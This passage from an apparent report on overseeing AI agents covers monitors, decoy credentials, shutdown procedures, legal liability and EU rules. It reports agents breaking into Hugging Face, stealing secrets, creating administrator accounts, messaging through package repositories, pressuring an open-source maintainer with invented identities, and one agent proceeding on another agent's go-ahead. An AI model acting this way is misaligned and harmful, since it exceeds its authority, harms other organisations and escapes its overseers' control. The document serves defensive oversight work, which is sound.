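One possible replacement is to examine the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate this activity into text. Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a monitor could still give a cluster operator a useful independent warning, particularly when the model's written reasoning reveals little. However, an operator using a closed model through its provider generally could not run one.

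Monitoring also has to cover everywhere agents run. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in July. By late August, OpenAI required its reasoning monitors to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in its newer Astra class, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

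Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than staff can check. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents issue 5.08 million commands a day, 51 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful commands and wrongly flags one harmless command in 1,000 would produce about 46 correct alerts a day and 5,080 false ones. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take 53 people eight hours. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless command in 100,000, about half of its alerts would be correct, but few monitors are likely to be that precise on a research cluster, where unusual commands are routine.

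Lee therefore recommends decoys, such as false credentials that open nothing. An honest user has little reason to try one, so an alert from a decoy is worth investigating. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. In the first section's example, a decoy password in the transfer script at B would have caught the agent when it tried to fetch the missing calibration file. The attempt was not malicious, but the agent's owner would want to know that it was trying other people's passwords. Decoys don't help against an agent that deletes files it is allowed to delete.

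### Approval by people and automatic responses

If an institution tried to prevent harm by having a person approve every step an agent takes, that person could not keep up. At the Harvard rate, one agent would ask for approval every 17 seconds, or about 15,250 times over a 72-hour weekend. The agent would also lose most of the speed that made it worth using.

One person's decision can still stop an attack. During the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code. The institute later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*.

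People can also make the wrong decision when they have plenty of time, as OpenAI's responders did when they let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert. The decision looks poor now, but the responders may have thought they were seeing a contained test behaving strangely, and stopping it would have had a definite downside.

The main argument for letting software respond first is that attacks move quickly. In the university attacks that Amazon reconstructed, agents were writing files to a server about 11 minutes after they began mapping the application. A person may need longer than that to read an alert, work out what it means and find the machine's administrator.

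OpenAI's own cluster provides a useful example, because the company published the times. All of these events took place on 19 July.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read the 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine beneath the package service |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

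The alert came before most of the known damage. OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its reasoning monitors find something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the same rule had applied to the 12:03 alert, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets. A one-hour response would still have been too slow to stop the 11-minute attack.

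OpenAI is building a system to end an evaluation when nobody answers the alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. PyPI already removes suspicious packages automatically. It took down Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, with no help from Anthropic, but 15 machines had run it by then.

Automatic shutdown can also do harm. A false alarm that killed every job in the universities' simulation could waste up to 400 GPU-hours, because 100 GPUs might each be close to the end of a four-hour job. At Eric Lu's price that is $1,400, though checkpoints would prevent most of the loss. The damage could be much worse if the agent were operating a laboratory instrument or halfway through moving a database. Someone who learned what triggers a shutdown could also set one off to disrupt the work.

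A sensible compromise is to automate the responses that are easy to reverse. When an alert arrives, software could immediately stop the agent from submitting jobs, opening new connections or deleting anything, but let running jobs continue briefly while a person decides whether to end them. A false alarm would then cause only a delay, though a malicious job could do further harm in the meantime. For an alert with very few innocent explanations, such as the use of a decoy administrator's password, it is probably better to end everything immediately.

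### Responsibility within a team of agents

Agents can also be asked to watch each other, but they often do it badly. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

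Some agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part because they considered it unethical, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data, but none had a recognised role that let them stop the group. An agreed safety lead might have made their objections more effective, although Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams doing assigned work, not hundreds of agents that had gathered without permission.

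An agent can also continue with unsafe work because another agent approves it. One agent paused because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A safety lead should therefore be able to halt work but not to approve what the owner has forbidden. If the three universities used a separate agent at each site, the coordinating agent could be the safety lead. A person should still hold the final authority, because anyone who misled the coordinating agent could mislead the others through it.

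### Stopping work at several organisations

Nothing like PARC's stop packet exists for an agent that works across several organisations. Hugging Face could remove OpenAI's agents from its own machines, but it could not end the runs that were sending them, and at first it did not know whose runs they were.

Stopping such an agent requires at least revoking its credentials (including any it created or stole), ending its running and queued jobs, finding any copies and background programs it has left, and then undoing its changes.

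OpenAI's response shows that shutting agents down can take days even when one company controls the model. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff ended six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later, it found and shut down another version that was still in light use.

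Incomplete cleanup after a run is dangerous because other agents may use what remains. Ending one run did not remove the access its agents had gained. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found key material that the earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

To undo changes, an institution must first find out what changed. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attack records and did in hours what it says would usually have taken days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. Lee advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack. Hugging Face still rebuilt about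 a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because its staff could not tell harmless test code left by the agents from real malware.

Some changes cannot be undone. A university can restore a deleted folder from a backup, but it cannot recall private data that an agent has published or that a stranger has copied.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on Sunday the research group's leader at A wants to stop the simulation's agent. If the leader revokes the agent's keys first, it can do nothing new, but its jobs at B and C continue, and the leader may no longer be able to cancel them through its accounts. If the leader cancels the jobs first, the agent may submit more. An administrator at each site could do both at once, so the agreement should name someone at each who can do so at any hour. Lee's post-mortem also recommends that organisations authorise shutdowns in advance.

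Under the grant in the previous section, each site renews the agent's 12-hour key while the simulation has work there, so if nobody answers at C, C could go on renewing the key until Tuesday morning. A better rule would require the owner to confirm each renewal. If the owner stopped confirming, the key would expire within 12 hours, and any job that started just before then would end within another four hours. The agent would stop at C within 16 hours even if nobody there read a message, provided that C's scheduler also refused to start queued jobs after the key expired. But somebody at A would have to confirm the renewals twice a day over the holiday.

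Microsoft has proposed that developers make agents easier to stop. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to let a task fail rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it published the draft, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

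Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies using an advanced AI model should treat it like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026).

Both are good rules, but they mostly concern the agent itself. A model that fully accepts shutdown may still leave 40 jobs in a queue at another university and two scripts running on a login node. Nadella's rule is also easier to apply inside one company than across three universities, where a person authorised at one has no authority over the machines at another.

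### When nobody intended the break-in

In August 2026, Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. He also asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

The main difference is intent. Morris released a program he had designed to enter other people's computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in sandboxes, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents planned the break-in, but the law punishes people and companies, and courts have not settled whether an agent's plan can count as its operator's intent.

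OpenAI is more exposed to an accusation of recklessness or negligence. By 5 July its staff had evidence that agents had taken over the package service. It repaired the known flaws before the tests resumed, which counts in its favour, but it had not dealt with the agents' behaviour. These facts may matter more in a lawsuit over damage than in a criminal case that requires proof of intentional access.

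An operator's instructions could also change its legal position. A researcher who tells an agent to get a missing file by any means and never accept a refusal, as Irregular told its test agents, would find it harder to claim that a break-in was wholly unexpected than one who authorised the agent only to fetch the file from a named folder.

State officials have begun to investigate. Fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena, according to Axios.

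### Notice and independent investigation

An organisation cannot replace stolen credentials or warn its users until it knows about the intrusion. Three days after finding its first three incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, but the earliest incident had happened about three months earlier. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, while Australia waited at least ten weeks to hear about Medicare.

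Any legal deadline for disclosing an intrusion would have to specify when the period starts. If it starts on the day of the intrusion, even an honest operator may miss the deadline before learning that anything happened, but if it starts on discovery, an operator that never examines its records never has to notify anybody. Starting the period on discovery and requiring operators to review agents' records regularly would avoid both problems. Lee's post-mortem leaves open the questions of liability and disclosure deadlines, and the Institute for Security and Technology asks what a standard disclosure should contain, since each organisation has published a different amount of detail.

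Operators also largely control what outsiders learn. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the findings of Wijk and colleagues, though they took no payment from the company and could state whether it had removed anything important. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper independent investigations, in which investigators could search the training data for similar behaviour and test how a model behaves when parts of that data are left out. This would help to establish why agents did what they did, but it would be expensive and would require companies to give access to some of their most closely guarded records.

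### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

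The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

The companies may be able to rely on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers this kind of testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The argument is a serious one because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

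But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on real systems. The companies could answer that this phrase refers to tests deliberately carried out in the real world, while theirs were meant to stay in a sandbox. That answer would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already available to the public. Another, practical objection to a broad exemption is that it would leave models outside the law while developers test them with the fewest safeguards.

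The Commission's new powers apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, so they would do little for University C if University A's agent deleted C's data. The three universities would have to agree among themselves, before the weekend, who pays for repairs, how quickly each must tell the others about a problem and who keeps the logs.
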